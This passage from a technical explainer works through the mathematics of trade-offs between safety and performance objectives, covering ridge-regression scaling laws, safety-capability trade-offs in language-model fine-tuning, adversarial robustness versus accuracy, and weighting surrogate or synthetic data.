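| 100 million | 0.0019 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 1 billion | 0.0009 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

If the penalty is too small, the loss stops falling at about 6,700 examples, where it is ten times the lowest loss reached with the best penalty. More data doesn't help because each new example lets the regression fit another minor direction, and a tenth of those examples have the wrong label for performance.

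At 1,000 examples, the three columns agree. The finite-data error is 0.096, and the safety labels can add at most about 0.055 to it, even without a penalty. The regression has still learned so little about the minor directions that contradictory labels for a tenth of the data make little difference. Jagadeesan and colleagues describe the loss in this range as that of a regression with N performance labels, so the developer benefits from all the data, not only the share labelled for performance.

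That interpretation is a little generous. If the developer discarded the 100 safety labels and trained on the other 900 examples, N^−ν would rise by only 4 per cent, which is too small a difference to establish from a law that holds only up to constants. The result does show that the safety labels do little harm to performance in a small dataset. Whether data for one target can speed up learning of another is a separate question. In *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026), for instance, the best choice is sometimes to combine the two datasets and sometimes to use only one.

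The mix and the correlation have a large effect on where the slowdown begins:

| α | ρ | Slowdown begins | Loss reaches its floor | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 59 | 910 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 6,700 | 59 million | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 760,000 | 6.7 billion | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 5.9 million | 450 trillion | 0.00005 |

Raising the correlation moves both boundaries by the same factor. At α = 0.9, the intermediate range therefore ends at about 8,700 times the number of examples at which it began, whatever the correlation. With an even split of labels, that ratio is only about 15, so the loss goes almost directly from the normal rate to its floor. A developer with few safety labels may never collect enough data to get near the floor, so the slower exponent matters more to that developer than the floor does. This slowdown also lets a competitor with a looser safety cap catch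 up with less data.

### The approach to the floor

An exponent of 0 does not mean that further data are useless. It means that they can improve the loss by no more than a constant factor. To measure what remains, Jagadeesan and colleagues subtract the loss of the unlimited-data pooled fit, (1 − α)²L*, and study the difference, which they call the excess loss. For α of at least 0.75, Theorem 9 gives it as

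Θ(k^−ν + (1 − α)(1 − ρ)k^−ν′ + (1 − α)(1 − ρ)k/N)

where ν′ = min(1 + γ, γ + δ). The mixture error has gone, and in its place is a term for how slowly the regression learns the compromise itself.

With the best penalty, the excess loss follows the same formulas as the loss in the small-data and intermediate ranges. Once N exceeds c^(−(ν′+1)/(ν−ν′)), Corollary 10 (Theorem 3 in its short form) gives

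c N^(−ν′/(ν′+1))

This last stage exists only if δ > 1, because otherwise ν′ = ν. For example, if γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, then ν = 2.5 and ν′ = 1.5. With c = 0.05, the exponent of the excess loss drops from 2.5 to 0.71 after about three examples, and to 0.6 after about 1,800.

At ν = 0.34, δ has to be below 0.34, so the last stage never begins. The excess loss keeps falling with an exponent of 0.25, from about 0.0044 at 100 million examples to about 0.0024 at a billion, but only with the right penalty. With the large-data penalty in the earlier table, ((1 − α)N)^−(1+γ), the overfitting error stays as large as the mixture error however much data the developer adds. That is good enough if constant factors don't matter, but the excess loss never vanishes. The intermediate formula, (c/N)^((1+γ)/(ν+1)), gives a somewhat larger penalty and brings the loss down to (1 − α)²L*. A developer with a language-model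 exponent could therefore use it throughout that range and beyond.

### The safety loss with limited data

The theorems above concern performance. For safety, the main text of *Safety vs. Performance* uses the unlimited-data value α²L*, even for a company with few examples. The safety cap then depends only on the mixing fraction, so the company can choose its ridge penalty purely for performance.

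In the earlier example with 1,000 coefficients and 2,000 training examples, this shortcut would give a safety loss of 4.5, while Lemma 6 gives 6 without a ridge penalty and 4.75 with a penalty of 0.15. The penalty lowers the safety loss here partly because it shrinks the coefficients, which moves a predictor trained mostly for performance away from the performance target and can bring it closer to the safety target. For example, predictor D had a safety loss of 5, compared with 8 for predictor A.

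Appendix E of the paper drops the shortcut. Jagadeesan and colleagues there calculate the safety loss from Lemma 6, with β1 and β2 exchanged and α replaced by 1 − α. A company now has to choose its mix and its penalty together, and if it has too little data, it may find no allowed combination that meets the cap. For δ of at most 1 and α of at least a half, they prove that the safety loss can fall below α²L* by at most a constant times k^−ν, and exceed it by at most a constant times

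k^−ν + (1 − α)(1 − ρ)k/N

For α = 0.9, ρ = 0.5 and ν = 0.34, α²L* is about 2.9. With a million examples and the balanced penalty, the allowance for exceeding this value is about 0.03, or 1 per cent, before constants. The shortcut is therefore probably harmless for large datasets in the range the paper studies, where the safety loss is always large because performance has at least half of the labels. The appendix leaves the result for a company with unlimited data unchanged. For companies with limited data, it gives only one-sided bounds on how much data a competitor needs, whereas the main text gives matching upper and lower bounds.

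### How far to trust the numbers

The hidden constants matter a good deal. For ν = 0.34 and ρ = 0.5, L* is about 3.54, so the exact floor at α = 0.9 is 0.01 × 3.54 ≈ 0.035 and not 0.005. The tenfold cost of too small a penalty also shrinks once the constants are included. Without any penalty, q approaches γ/(1 + γ) as N grows, and the simplified form of Lemma 6 then gives a limit of

(1 − α)²L* + γα(1 − α)L*

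If γ = 0.17, this is about 0.09, or 2.5 times the floor. Since γ must be below 0.34 here, the ratio can't exceed about 4. A missing penalty still makes the result worse, but by much less than the scaling law alone implies.

Errors in the constants shift the boundaries between the ranges even more, because solving for N raises the constants to the power 1/ν, which is almost 3. If the finite-data error were twice as large relative to the overfitting error, the slowdown would begin at about 52,000 examples instead of 6,700. The exponents are more reliable than these boundaries, and none of the figures is a forecast of how many documents or conversations a developer needs.

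Jagadeesan and colleagues do not bound the gap between the deterministic equivalent and the actual loss, but it may be possible to do so. *The φ Curve* collects results on deterministic equivalents that hold at finite sizes, but these results do not cover labels from two targets.

The language-model example falls outside the assumptions of Lemma 6, which requires the squared coefficients of each target to have a bounded sum. In that example δ is below 0.34, so the sum of i^−δ over all directions is infinite. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that real data can violate this condition, but suspect that a different version of the underlying random-matrix result would remove it. Until someone proves this, the three ranges at ν = 0.34 are a plausible extrapolation.

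The theorems also leave out developers who must keep the safety loss below L*/4, since they need an α below a half.

The model's labels contain no random errors, which exaggerates the contrast between one target and two. Mistakes by human labellers, treated as noise of variance σ², would add an overfitting error of about σ²k/N even if every label served performance. Balancing this error against k^−ν gives the same slower exponent, ν/(ν + 1). A slowdown in a real system would therefore not be evidence of conflicting objectives, since careless labelling could also cause it. The error floor is a more distinctive sign of conflict, because the safety labels still bias the predictor when there is enough data for random errors to average out.

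## Must the two objectives conflict at all?

In the central model, the two objectives conflict because their targets disagree and one predictor has to meet both on the same inputs. Real objectives may not conflict in this way. For example, if a developer collects performance data from coding requests and safety data from questions about poisons, one predictor could do well on both. But even when a perfect predictor for both objectives exists, a regression fitted to too few examples may get better at one objective and worse at the other. A trade-off seen in training can therefore come from the task itself or only from a shortage of data.

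### Separate inputs for each objective

Suppose that the performance inputs have covariance matrix Σ1 and the safety inputs have covariance matrix Σ2. Each loss is then an average over its own inputs:

L1(β) = (β − β1)ᵀΣ1(β − β1)

L2(β) = (β − β2)ᵀΣ2(β − β2)

With unlimited data and no ridge penalty, the pooled fit still minimises αL1 + (1 − α)L2. Setting the derivative to zero gives

αΣ1(β − β1) + (1 − α)Σ2(β − β2) = 0

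and therefore

β = (αΣ1 + (1 − α)Σ2)⁻¹(αΣ1β1 + (1 − α)Σ2β2)

If Σ1 = Σ2, the matrices cancel and β is the weighted average of the targets, as before. If they differ, each target has more influence along the directions in which its own inputs vary more.

For example, let each input consist of two numbers. Among performance inputs the first number has variance 1 and the second has variance s, while among safety inputs the variances are the other way round. In matrix form, Σ1 = diag(1, s) and Σ2 = diag(s, 1). The value of s, from 0 to 1, measures the context overlap. Let the targets be β1 = (1, 1) and β2 = (0, 0), and let α = 0.5. The matrix to invert is then (1 + s)/2 times the identity, and the pooled fit is

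β = (1/(1 + s), s/(1 + s))

It misses the performance target by s/(1 + s) on the first coefficient and by 1/(1 + s) on the second. Weighting the squares of these errors by the variances 1 and s gives

L1 = s²/(1 + s)² + s/(1 + s)² = s/(1 + s)

The safety loss is the same by symmetry.

| Overlap s | Pooled fit | Performance loss | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | (0.91, 0.09) | 0.09 | 0.09 |
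| 0.5 | (0.67, 0.33) | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without overlap, the pooled fit takes its first coefficient from the performance target and its second from the safety target. Both losses are zero, even though the targets differ by an expected squared difference of 1 on either set of inputs, because the predictor can match each target along the direction in which that target's data vary.

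At s = 0, the mixing fraction doesn't matter either, as long as both kinds of label are present, but it does matter with even a little overlap. Suppose s = 0.01 and only 1 per cent of the labels are for safety. The performance data barely vary along the second number, but they outnumber the safety data 99 to 1 and pull the second coefficient halfway to the performance target. The safety loss is then about 0.26, compared with 0.01 for an even mix. A large performance dataset can therefore undo much of the effect of a small safety dataset even if the two overlap only slightly.

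The overlap that matters in a regression is between directions and not between individual inputs. Two datasets with no input in common can still conflict if they vary along the same direction, because one coefficient has to serve both. (That kind of conflict comes from too small a model.)

### Context overlap in language models

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, derive a related result for language models. They consider a developer who takes a model already trained to be safe and trains it further on a task such as coding. This can weaken the model's safety even if the task data contain nothing harmful. One remedy is to add safety examples and minimise

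task loss + w × safety loss

where both are the negative-logarithm losses that language models usually train on. The weight w, which the paper writes as λ, is unrelated to the ridge penalty. It corresponds to a mixing fraction of α = 1/(1 + w). The capability gap is the task loss minus its lowest possible value, and the safety gap is the same difference for the safety loss.

Theorem 1 covers developers who no longer have the original safety data and use a substitute. It bounds the safety gap by the sum of a term of order 1/w and terms that grow with the differences between the original and substitute data, in both inputs and desired outputs. Raising w shrinks only the 1/w term, so the theorem doesn't guarantee full safety when the substitute is poor.

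Theorem 2 bounds the capability gap:

capability gap ≤ w Σₓ D(x) K(x)

The sum includes only inputs x that occur in both datasets. D(x) is the share of the safety data with input x. K(x) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities for x in the safety data are from those in the task data. It is zero if they are the same.

Only the shared inputs contribute to the bound, as a comparison with a hybrid model shows. The hybrid fits the task data as well as possible on every task input and the safety data as well as possible on every other input. Its task loss is the minimum, and its safety loss is above the minimum only because of the shared inputs. The trained model minimises the weighted total, so its total is no higher than the hybrid's. If the trained model's task loss is higher than the hybrid's, its safety loss must be lower, but it can't be lower than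 the minimum. The capability gap is therefore at most w times the hybrid's excess safety loss, which is the sum in the theorem.

When the two datasets share no inputs, the hybrid minimises both losses at once, so the trained model does too, for any w above zero. This argument works only if the model is flexible enough to represent the hybrid. Chen and colleagues assume that the model can produce the outputs in each dataset, which doesn't quite guarantee that it can produce both sets of outputs at once.

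The theorem gives only an upper bound, which can be loose. Suppose both datasets consist of the same contested requests. The task data contain a full answer 90 per cent of the time and a refusal 10 per cent of the time, and the safety data have the opposite shares. K is then about 1.76, so with w = 0.5 the bound on the capability gap is 0.88. The model that minimises the total gives a full answer 63 per cent of the time, and its capability gap is only 0.19. If such requests made up a twentieth of each dataset and nothing else overlapped, the bound and the gap would each be a twentieth as large. If the task data never contained a refusal and the safety data never contained an answer, K would be infinite and the bound useless, although the true gap at full overlap would be only 0.41.

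Chen and colleagues tested their results on Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023 and which is small and old by current standards. They first trained it on Orca, a collection of general instructions with answers written by GPT-4. Orca stood in for the original safety data. They then trained the model on other datasets, using 20,000 examples from each and values of w from 0.1 to 0.9.

A test of Theorem 1 compared three substitutes for the safety data. Orca itself gave the smallest safety gap, followed by a version of the Alpaca instruction dataset with answers from GPT-4, and then by the original Alpaca, whose answers came from an older OpenAI model. The two versions of Alpaca have the same inputs, so the difference between their safety gaps comes from the answers. This is fairly clean evidence that a substitute's target outputs matter.

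The test of context overlap is weaker. With Orca as the safety data, training on Commitpackft, a set of requests to modify code, left a smaller capability gap than training on Alpaca. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the small overlap between code requests and Orca's general text. But code also differs from general text in other ways, such as how predictable the answers are, and the experiment did not vary the overlap while keeping the task the same. Alpaca and Orca probably share few prompts word for word, so the experiment compares how similar the datasets are, which is closer to the shared directions of the regression than to the shared inputs of Theorem 2.

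The experiments also did not measure refusals or harmful answers. The "safety gap" was the rise in loss on general instructions, so the results concern how well a model keeps one kind of training while it learns another. They do not establish whether safety training in the usual sense behaves the same way.

### A conflict that unlimited data cannot remove

Researchers have studied the source of the conflict in more detail for robustness, a safety objective that requires a predictor to be right even when an adversary slightly changes the input. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a classifier gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it gets right when the adversary makes the worst change allowed. Adversarial training, the usual way to raise robust accuracy, means training on inputs altered this way.

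*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which any classifier with high standard accuracy must have low robust accuracy. Each label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input contains one strong feature, which equals the label with probability p, and d weak features, each normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of η times the label.

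With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51 per cent of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has the right sign 99.9 per cent of the time. If the adversary can change every feature by up to 2η = 0.06, it can move the mean of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03 when the label is +1, and their average then has the wrong sign 99.9 per cent of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 doesn't affect its sign.

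An accurate classifier has to decide what to do when the strong feature and the weak average disagree. Treat the weak average as always right on unaltered inputs and always wrong on altered ones, and let f be the share of disagreements in which the classifier follows it. On unaltered inputs, disagreements occur with probability 1 − p, and following the weak average is correct. On altered inputs, they occur with probability p, and following it is wrong. (In the remaining altered inputs, both point the wrong way.) This gives

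standard accuracy = p + (1 − p)f

robust accuracy = p(1 − f)

Eliminating f gives

robust accuracy = p/(1 − p) × (1 − standard accuracy)

Tsipras and colleagues prove in Theorem 2.1 that no classifier can have a robust accuracy above this, given its standard accuracy.

| Share f | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 99% | 19% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |

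The frontier is a straight line, as it was for language models that either answer or refuse. Each additional percentage point of standard accuracy lowers robust accuracy by 19 points.

More data can't help because the classifier is already built with full knowledge of the distribution. The difficulty is a form of context overlap. An altered input with label +1 looks exactly like an unaltered input with label −1 whose strong feature happens to be wrong, so the two objectives require different answers to the same input.

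Real image classifiers also show a trade-off, though a less extreme one. Tsipras and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Ordinary training gave a standard accuracy of 92.2 per cent, but a robust accuracy of zero against changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel. Adversarial training lowered standard accuracy to 79.6 per cent and raised robust accuracy to 41.9 per cent. Training on half unaltered and half altered images gave 84.7 and 37.6 per cent, between the other two results on both measures.

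Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, derive the frontier for a regression. The inputs are independent normal variables with variance 1, the labels follow a true rule β0 plus random noise of variance σ², and the adversary can move an input by a distance of up to ε. Its best move is along the predictor's own coefficients, which increases the size of the error by ε‖β‖. Averaging the squared errors gives the standard loss S and the robust loss R, up to a common scaling factor:

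S = σ² + ‖β − β0‖²

R = S + ε²‖β‖² + 2√(2/π) ε‖β‖√S

Smaller coefficients give the adversary less to work with but make the ordinary predictions worse. Javanmard and colleagues prove that every good compromise has the form β = cβ0, a shrunken copy of the true rule. With σ = 1, ‖β0‖ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the formulas give:

| Shrinkage factor c | Standard loss | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.05 |
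| 0.8 | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.76 |

Shrinking the coefficients further raises both losses. As in the central model, the first small step away from the performance optimum raises the performance loss only slightly. The size of the training set doesn't appear in the formulas, so the conflict remains even with unlimited data.

The conflict does depend on the noise, however. If σ = 0 and ε is below √(2/π), or about 0.8, the formulas put the minimum of both losses at c = 1, so the conflict disappears. With noisy labels, even the true rule makes errors, and the adversary can enlarge them. The "fundamental" trade-off that Javanmard and colleagues describe therefore occurs only if the labels contain random errors or the adversary is fairly strong.

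### A conflict that more data can remove

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that a trade-off can arise even when one linear rule is perfect on both objectives and every label is correct. They study regressions with more coefficients than examples, so many rules fit the training data exactly. The fitted rule is the one with the smallest coefficients.

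Their simplest example has three coefficients. In a concrete version, the true rule is (1, 0, 1), and each input has three independent, normally distributed coordinates with mean zero and variances of 1, 10 and 1. The adversary may add (1, 1, −1) to an input or subtract it, which doesn't change the true output because 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

Suppose the only training example is (0, 0, 1), with label 1. The smallest coefficients that fit it are (0, 0, 1). The predictor does not use the first number, so its standard loss is 1. The adversary can shift the predictor's output by 1, which raises the robust loss to about 3.6.

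Adding the altered example (1, 1, 0), also correctly labelled 1, changes the fit to (0.5, 0.5, 1). The adversary can no longer affect the output, and the robust loss falls to 2.75, but the standard loss rises to the same value. The new example requires only that the first two coefficients add up to 1, and the regression splits this equally between them. The second coefficient is therefore 0.5 instead of its true value of zero, and the second number's large variance means that any error in its coefficient greatly increases the loss.

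The conflict disappears if the developer adds one more example, (0, 1, 0) with its correct label of 0, because only the true rule then fits and both losses are zero. It also disappears if the first two numbers both have a variance of 1, in which case the altered example lowers the standard loss from 1 to 0.5. More generally, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that adding correctly labelled examples never raises the standard loss when the covariance matrix is the identity. The conflict arises because the regression keeps the coefficients small, while the loss also depends on how much the inputs vary.

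Unlabelled inputs can correct this mismatch because they reveal the variances. Raghunathan and colleagues analyse robust self-training, a method in which the developer first fits a predictor to the labelled data and then uses it to label many more inputs. A second predictor stays as close as possible to the first one's outputs on those inputs, while also fitting the original labels and ignoring the adversary's changes. In the example, the first two coefficients must still add up to 1, but the method now minimises

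b1² + 10b2²

The solution is b1 = 10/11 and b2 = 1/11.

| Training data | Coefficients | Standard loss | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 3.6 |
| With altered example | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| With unlabelled inputs | (0.91, 0.09, 1) | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Their Theorem 2 guarantees that this method's standard loss is never higher than the first predictor's, and that its robust loss equals its standard loss. The proof assumes unlimited unlabelled inputs, noiseless labels and a true rule whose outputs the adversary cannot change. An earlier paper, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), reports that self-training removes most of the trade-off in a related example, where the true function is a staircase and a straight line already fits most of the data.

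For neural networks, the method reduces the trade-off without removing it. Raghunathan and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with and without 500,000 unlabelled images:

| Training | Unlabelled images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
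| Adversarial, with self-training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The unlabelled images improved adversarial training on both measures. They also helped ordinary training, so the fair comparison is between the last two rows. Adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by 7.9 points without the extra images and by 4.6 points with them. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) describes such data as pushing the frontier outward, which fits these figures because the conflict shrank but did not vanish.

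Some kinds of robustness did not conflict with standard accuracy. When the adversary could only rotate and shift the images, training on the worst of ten random changes raised robust accuracy from 0.2 to 73.9 per cent and standard accuracy from 94.6 to 95.0 per cent.

### Telling the two kinds of conflict apart

The most direct way to test whether the objectives must conflict is to take inputs that matter for both and check whether a single output would satisfy both. If the performance labellers want a full answer to a request and the safety labellers want a refusal, the objectives must conflict on that request. But if both would accept the same carefully worded answer, the conflict is avoidable, even if the current model fails to produce that answer.

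For image classifiers, researchers disagree about the result of this test. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that people are both accurate and robust classifiers, since they don't notice the small changes an adversary makes, so there should be no trade-off with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. The human example shows that a classifier can be robust and quite accurate, but not that the most accurate classifier is robust, so a small built-in conflict could remain.

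Another test is to increase the amount of data. At each training-set size, a developer trains one predictor on the performance objective alone and another on both objectives, and records by how much the second has the higher performance loss. If this gap approaches a fixed level plus a power law, measuring it at three sizes, each ten times the one before, is enough to estimate the level. Calling the gaps E1, E2 and E3, the estimate for unlimited data is

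(E1E3 − E2²)/(E1 + E3 − 2E2)

For example, gaps of 0.1, 0.0457 and 0.0209 give an estimate of almost zero, so the conflict would come from limited data. Gaps of 0.1, 0.0674 and 0.0525 give about 0.04, which would be the built-in part. The gap shrinks in both cases, so a shrinking gap alone doesn't show whether part of the conflict is built in.

A small performance gap on a small training set doesn't show whether the objectives conflict, either. In the central model, where the conflict is built in, the safety labels barely changed performance at 1,000 examples. Javanmard and colleagues found that adversarial training even lowers the standard loss when there are fewer examples than coefficients, because it acts much like a ridge penalty. Their inputs all have the same variance, so Raghunathan's problem cannot occur. With plenty of data, adversarial training raised the standard loss.

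Experiments on images also gave conflicting results. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved standard accuracy on small datasets, particularly of handwritten digits, and reduced it on large ones. Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the harm shrank as the labelled data grew. Both patterns could occur in the same task. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min, Chen and Karbasi that, as the data grows, the gap first widens and then shrinks to nothing if the adversary is weak, but persists if the adversary is strong. The developer should therefore apply the formula only to dataset sizes at which the gap is already falling steadily.

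Recent theoretical work describes more than one kind of conflict. In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026), adversarial training with unlimited data lowers standard accuracy by a fixed amount in some versions of the task and not at all in others. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) contains a toy model in which more hard training examples raise standard accuracy on hard test cases but lower robust accuracy, if the adversary's changes are larger than the signal in the data.

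*VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust image classifiers with ordinary ones, reports that the newest robust models are closer to ordinary accuracy but still well short of it, especially on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. This gap doesn't show that the two objectives inherently conflict, because the datasets have a fixed size and too little data could also cause it.

Even if the extrapolated gap stays above zero, the task may not be the cause. A model too simple to represent a good joint solution also leaves a gap that more data can't close. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) discusses this possibility for rigid classes of classifier. A developer who finds such a gap should repeat the measurements with a larger model before concluding that the objectives themselves conflict.

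## When does data gathered for another purpose help?

A company that cares only about performance may have a few thousand examples labelled for it and millions collected for another purpose, such as answers written by an older model or queries from a different product. It doesn't have to trade performance against another objective, so it only needs to know whether the extra examples lower the performance loss. They can help a great deal if they share the target and differ only in their inputs, but they can do harm if their labels follow a different target.

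### A smaller loss or a faster rate

If the loss falls as C × N^−ν, extra data can help by lowering C or by raising the exponent ν. At ν = 0.34, halving C lowers the loss as much as using 7.7 times as much data, whatever the size of the dataset. Raising ν from 0.34 to 0.4 lowers it as much as using 11 times as much data with a million examples, and 39 times as much with a billion.

Hashimoto (2021), in *Model Performance Scaling with Multiple Data Sources*, proposed a law for predicting how loss changes with the proportions of several data sources. The law uses a simple ratio of polynomials fitted to a few training runs. Its predictions for larger datasets explained about 90 per cent of the variation in loss on two standard tasks and about 83 per cent on machine translation and question answering, where many other methods did worse than chance. According to Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026),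 in *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?*, the mixture in this model changes only C, not the exponent.

That is probably too simple when the sources differ in quality. *Performance Scaling via Optimal Transport* (2023) reports that the exponent depends on the mixture when, for instance, one source is noisier than another, and that assuming a single exponent gives poor predictions. The more recent laws in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (Shukor, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) cover larger systems and predict a model's loss from its size, the number of training tokens and the weight of each kind of text. Such laws can help a developer choose a mixture, but they are fitted to training runs and don't explain why a mixture works.

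### Averaging accurate labels with biased ones

A model with a single parameter shows what biased labels can contribute. Suppose a developer wants the right output for one query and has n accurate labels, each equal to the right output plus a random error of variance σ². The developer also has m biased labels, which have the same random error but are centred on a value that is off by b. The estimate is the average of the accurate labels times 1 − w plus the average of the biased labels times w. Its expected squared error is

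w²b² + w²σ²/m + (1 − w)²σ²/n

The first term comes from the bias, and more labels don't reduce it. The other two come from the random errors. The sum is smallest at

w = (σ²/n)/(b² + σ²/m + σ²/n)

With n = 10 accurate labels, m = 20 biased labels, noise variance σ² = 4 and bias b = 1, the best weight on the biased labels is 0.4/1.6 = 0.25. The expected error is then 0.3, compared with 0.4 for the accurate labels alone. Pooling all 30 labels equally gives the biased ones a weight of two thirds and raises the error to 0.58.

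| Biased labels, m | Error, all labels pooled | Best weight w | Error at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Up to six biased labels improve the pooled average, because the reduction in random error outweighs the bias. After that, pooling is worse than throwing them away. With the best weight, more biased labels always help, but by less and less. The error at the best weight satisfies

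1/error = n/σ² + 1/(b² + σ²/m)

so the m biased labels are worth as much as σ²/(b² + σ²/m) accurate ones. Twenty of them are worth 3.3 accurate labels, and an unlimited number are worth σ²/b² = 4. This value doesn't depend on n. Four extra labels matter to a developer who has ten, but not to one who has ten thousand.

The developer needs a rough estimate of b to choose the weight. Any weight below twice the best one gives a lower error than discarding the biased labels. But if the developer assumes b = 1 and sets w = 0.25 when b is actually 2, the error is 0.49, which is higher than using the accurate labels alone would give.

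### Why unrelated data can lower the loss

Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, extend this calculation from one number to many and then to regression. They call the scarce data original and the plentiful data surrogate. Their method minimises

((1 − w)/n) Σ (losses on original examples) + (w/m) Σ (losses on surrogate examples) + penalty

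where the penalty can be a ridge penalty. (They write the weight as α.) When the developer estimates d numbers at once, the formulas above still hold, with σ²d in place of σ² and the squared distance between the two targets in place of b².

At the best weight, the error is always lower than with the original data alone, however far apart the targets are. Jain and colleagues trace this to Stein's paradox, a classical result in statistics. When one estimates three or more averages at once, moving all the estimates towards an arbitrary fixed point by a carefully chosen amount lowers the total expected squared error, because it reduces the random error by more than it adds in bias. The right amount can be worked out from the data. With only one or two averages, the original labels aren't enough to guarantee an improvement, so the developer needs outside knowledge of the bias.

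In one simulation, Jain and colleagues fitted regressions with 500 coefficients to 1,000 original examples plus surrogate examples from an unrelated target (ρ = 0). The surrogate data still lowered the loss on the original target. This is less remarkable than it sounds. The labels were noisy and the ridge penalty was only 2⁻¹⁰, so a regression on the original data alone has an excess loss of about 1, no better than a predictor that always returns 0. Almost any shrinkage helps such a regression. Using the effective penalty κ from the limited-data formulas, one can compare the alternatives:

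| Method | Excess loss |
|---|---|
| Original data, almost no penalty | 1.00 |
| Unlimited unrelated data, best weight | 0.56 |
| Original data, best ridge penalty | 0.41 |

A well-chosen ridge penalty does better than unlimited unrelated data because it shrinks the coefficients towards zero, which is closer to the original target than the unrelated data's target is. With that penalty, the best weight on the unrelated data is zero. Surrogate data are worth collecting if their target is closer to the original target than zero is. Otherwise, a ridge penalty gives the same benefit without the extra data.

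For other tasks, Jain and colleagues propose a scaling law. Let O be the excess loss after training on the n original examples alone, S the excess loss after training on the m surrogate examples alone, and S∞ its value with unlimited surrogate data. Both S and S∞ are measured on the original task. The excess loss of the mixture is then approximately

w²S∞ + [w²(S − S∞)^(1/β) + (1 − w)²O^(1/β)]^β

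where β is the exponent at which the loss falls with the amount of original data. At β = 1 this is the formula for the single query. Suppose that β = 0.5, O = 0.1, S∞ = 0.2 and S = 0.25. The best weight is about 0.23 and the loss is 0.088, a gain of 12 per cent over the original data alone. If the developer has four times as many surrogate as original examples and pools them equally, so that w = 0.8, the loss is 0.17.

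Jain and colleagues tested the law on several pairs of real datasets. To classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, they added either film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes or book reviews from Goodreads. To predict how long female cancer patients would live without their disease progressing, they added data on male patients. The law generally predicted how the loss would change with the weight, which is a harder test than predicting it from the amount of data alone. At the best weight, the loss kept falling as either dataset grew, but with equal pooling it sometimes rose as surrogate data was added. They describe the law as an approximation and note that it assumes a single exponent, although the original and surrogate data often had somewhat different ones.

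### A fixed share of wrong labels

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from a similar regression. "Synthetic data" usually means text or images produced by another model, but the paper uses the term for any data whose labels follow a different target from the one used in testing. A fraction p of the N training examples is synthetic, and one ridge regression learns from all of them with equal weight.

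Their Theorem 1 splits the test loss into the usual errors from bias and noise and a third term caused by the mismatch. As N grows, the usual errors vanish, but when all directions have equal variance the third term approaches

p²c²

where c² is the size of the conflict. This is the mixture error of the central model, (1 − α)²L*, in other symbols. Dohmatob and colleagues call the effect strong model collapse, because the loss stops improving unless the synthetic share itself goes to zero.

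They stress that a synthetic share of one in a thousand can be enough. That is true, but the floor is then only a millionth of c². If c² and the variance of the label noise are both 1, the loss on clean data is roughly the number of coefficients divided by N, so the floor starts to matter at about a million examples per coefficient. At a share of one in ten, it starts to matter at about a hundred.

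Dohmatob and colleagues disagree with Jain and colleagues mostly because the two teams hold different things fixed. Both use linear rules and let the labels differ while the inputs have the same covariance. Dohmatob and colleagues keep the synthetic share constant as the dataset grows, whereas Jain and colleagues choose a new weight for each pair of n and m. This table shows the difference for the single query. Half of the labels are biased, so m = n, with σ² = 4 and b = 1 as before.

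| Accurate labels, n | Accurate labels only | All labels pooled | Best weight w | Error at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.311 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.037 | 0.0385 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.252 | 0.004 | 0.00398 |
| 10,000 | 0.0004 | 0.2502 | 0.0004 | 0.0003998 |

The pooled error stops falling at p²b² = 0.25. The best weight avoids this floor only by shrinking towards zero as the data grow, which amounts to discarding the biased labels. Dohmatob and colleagues argue that weighting cannot generally prevent collapse, which is true of any fixed weight. In large datasets, weighting can prevent biased data from doing harm but can't make them useful.

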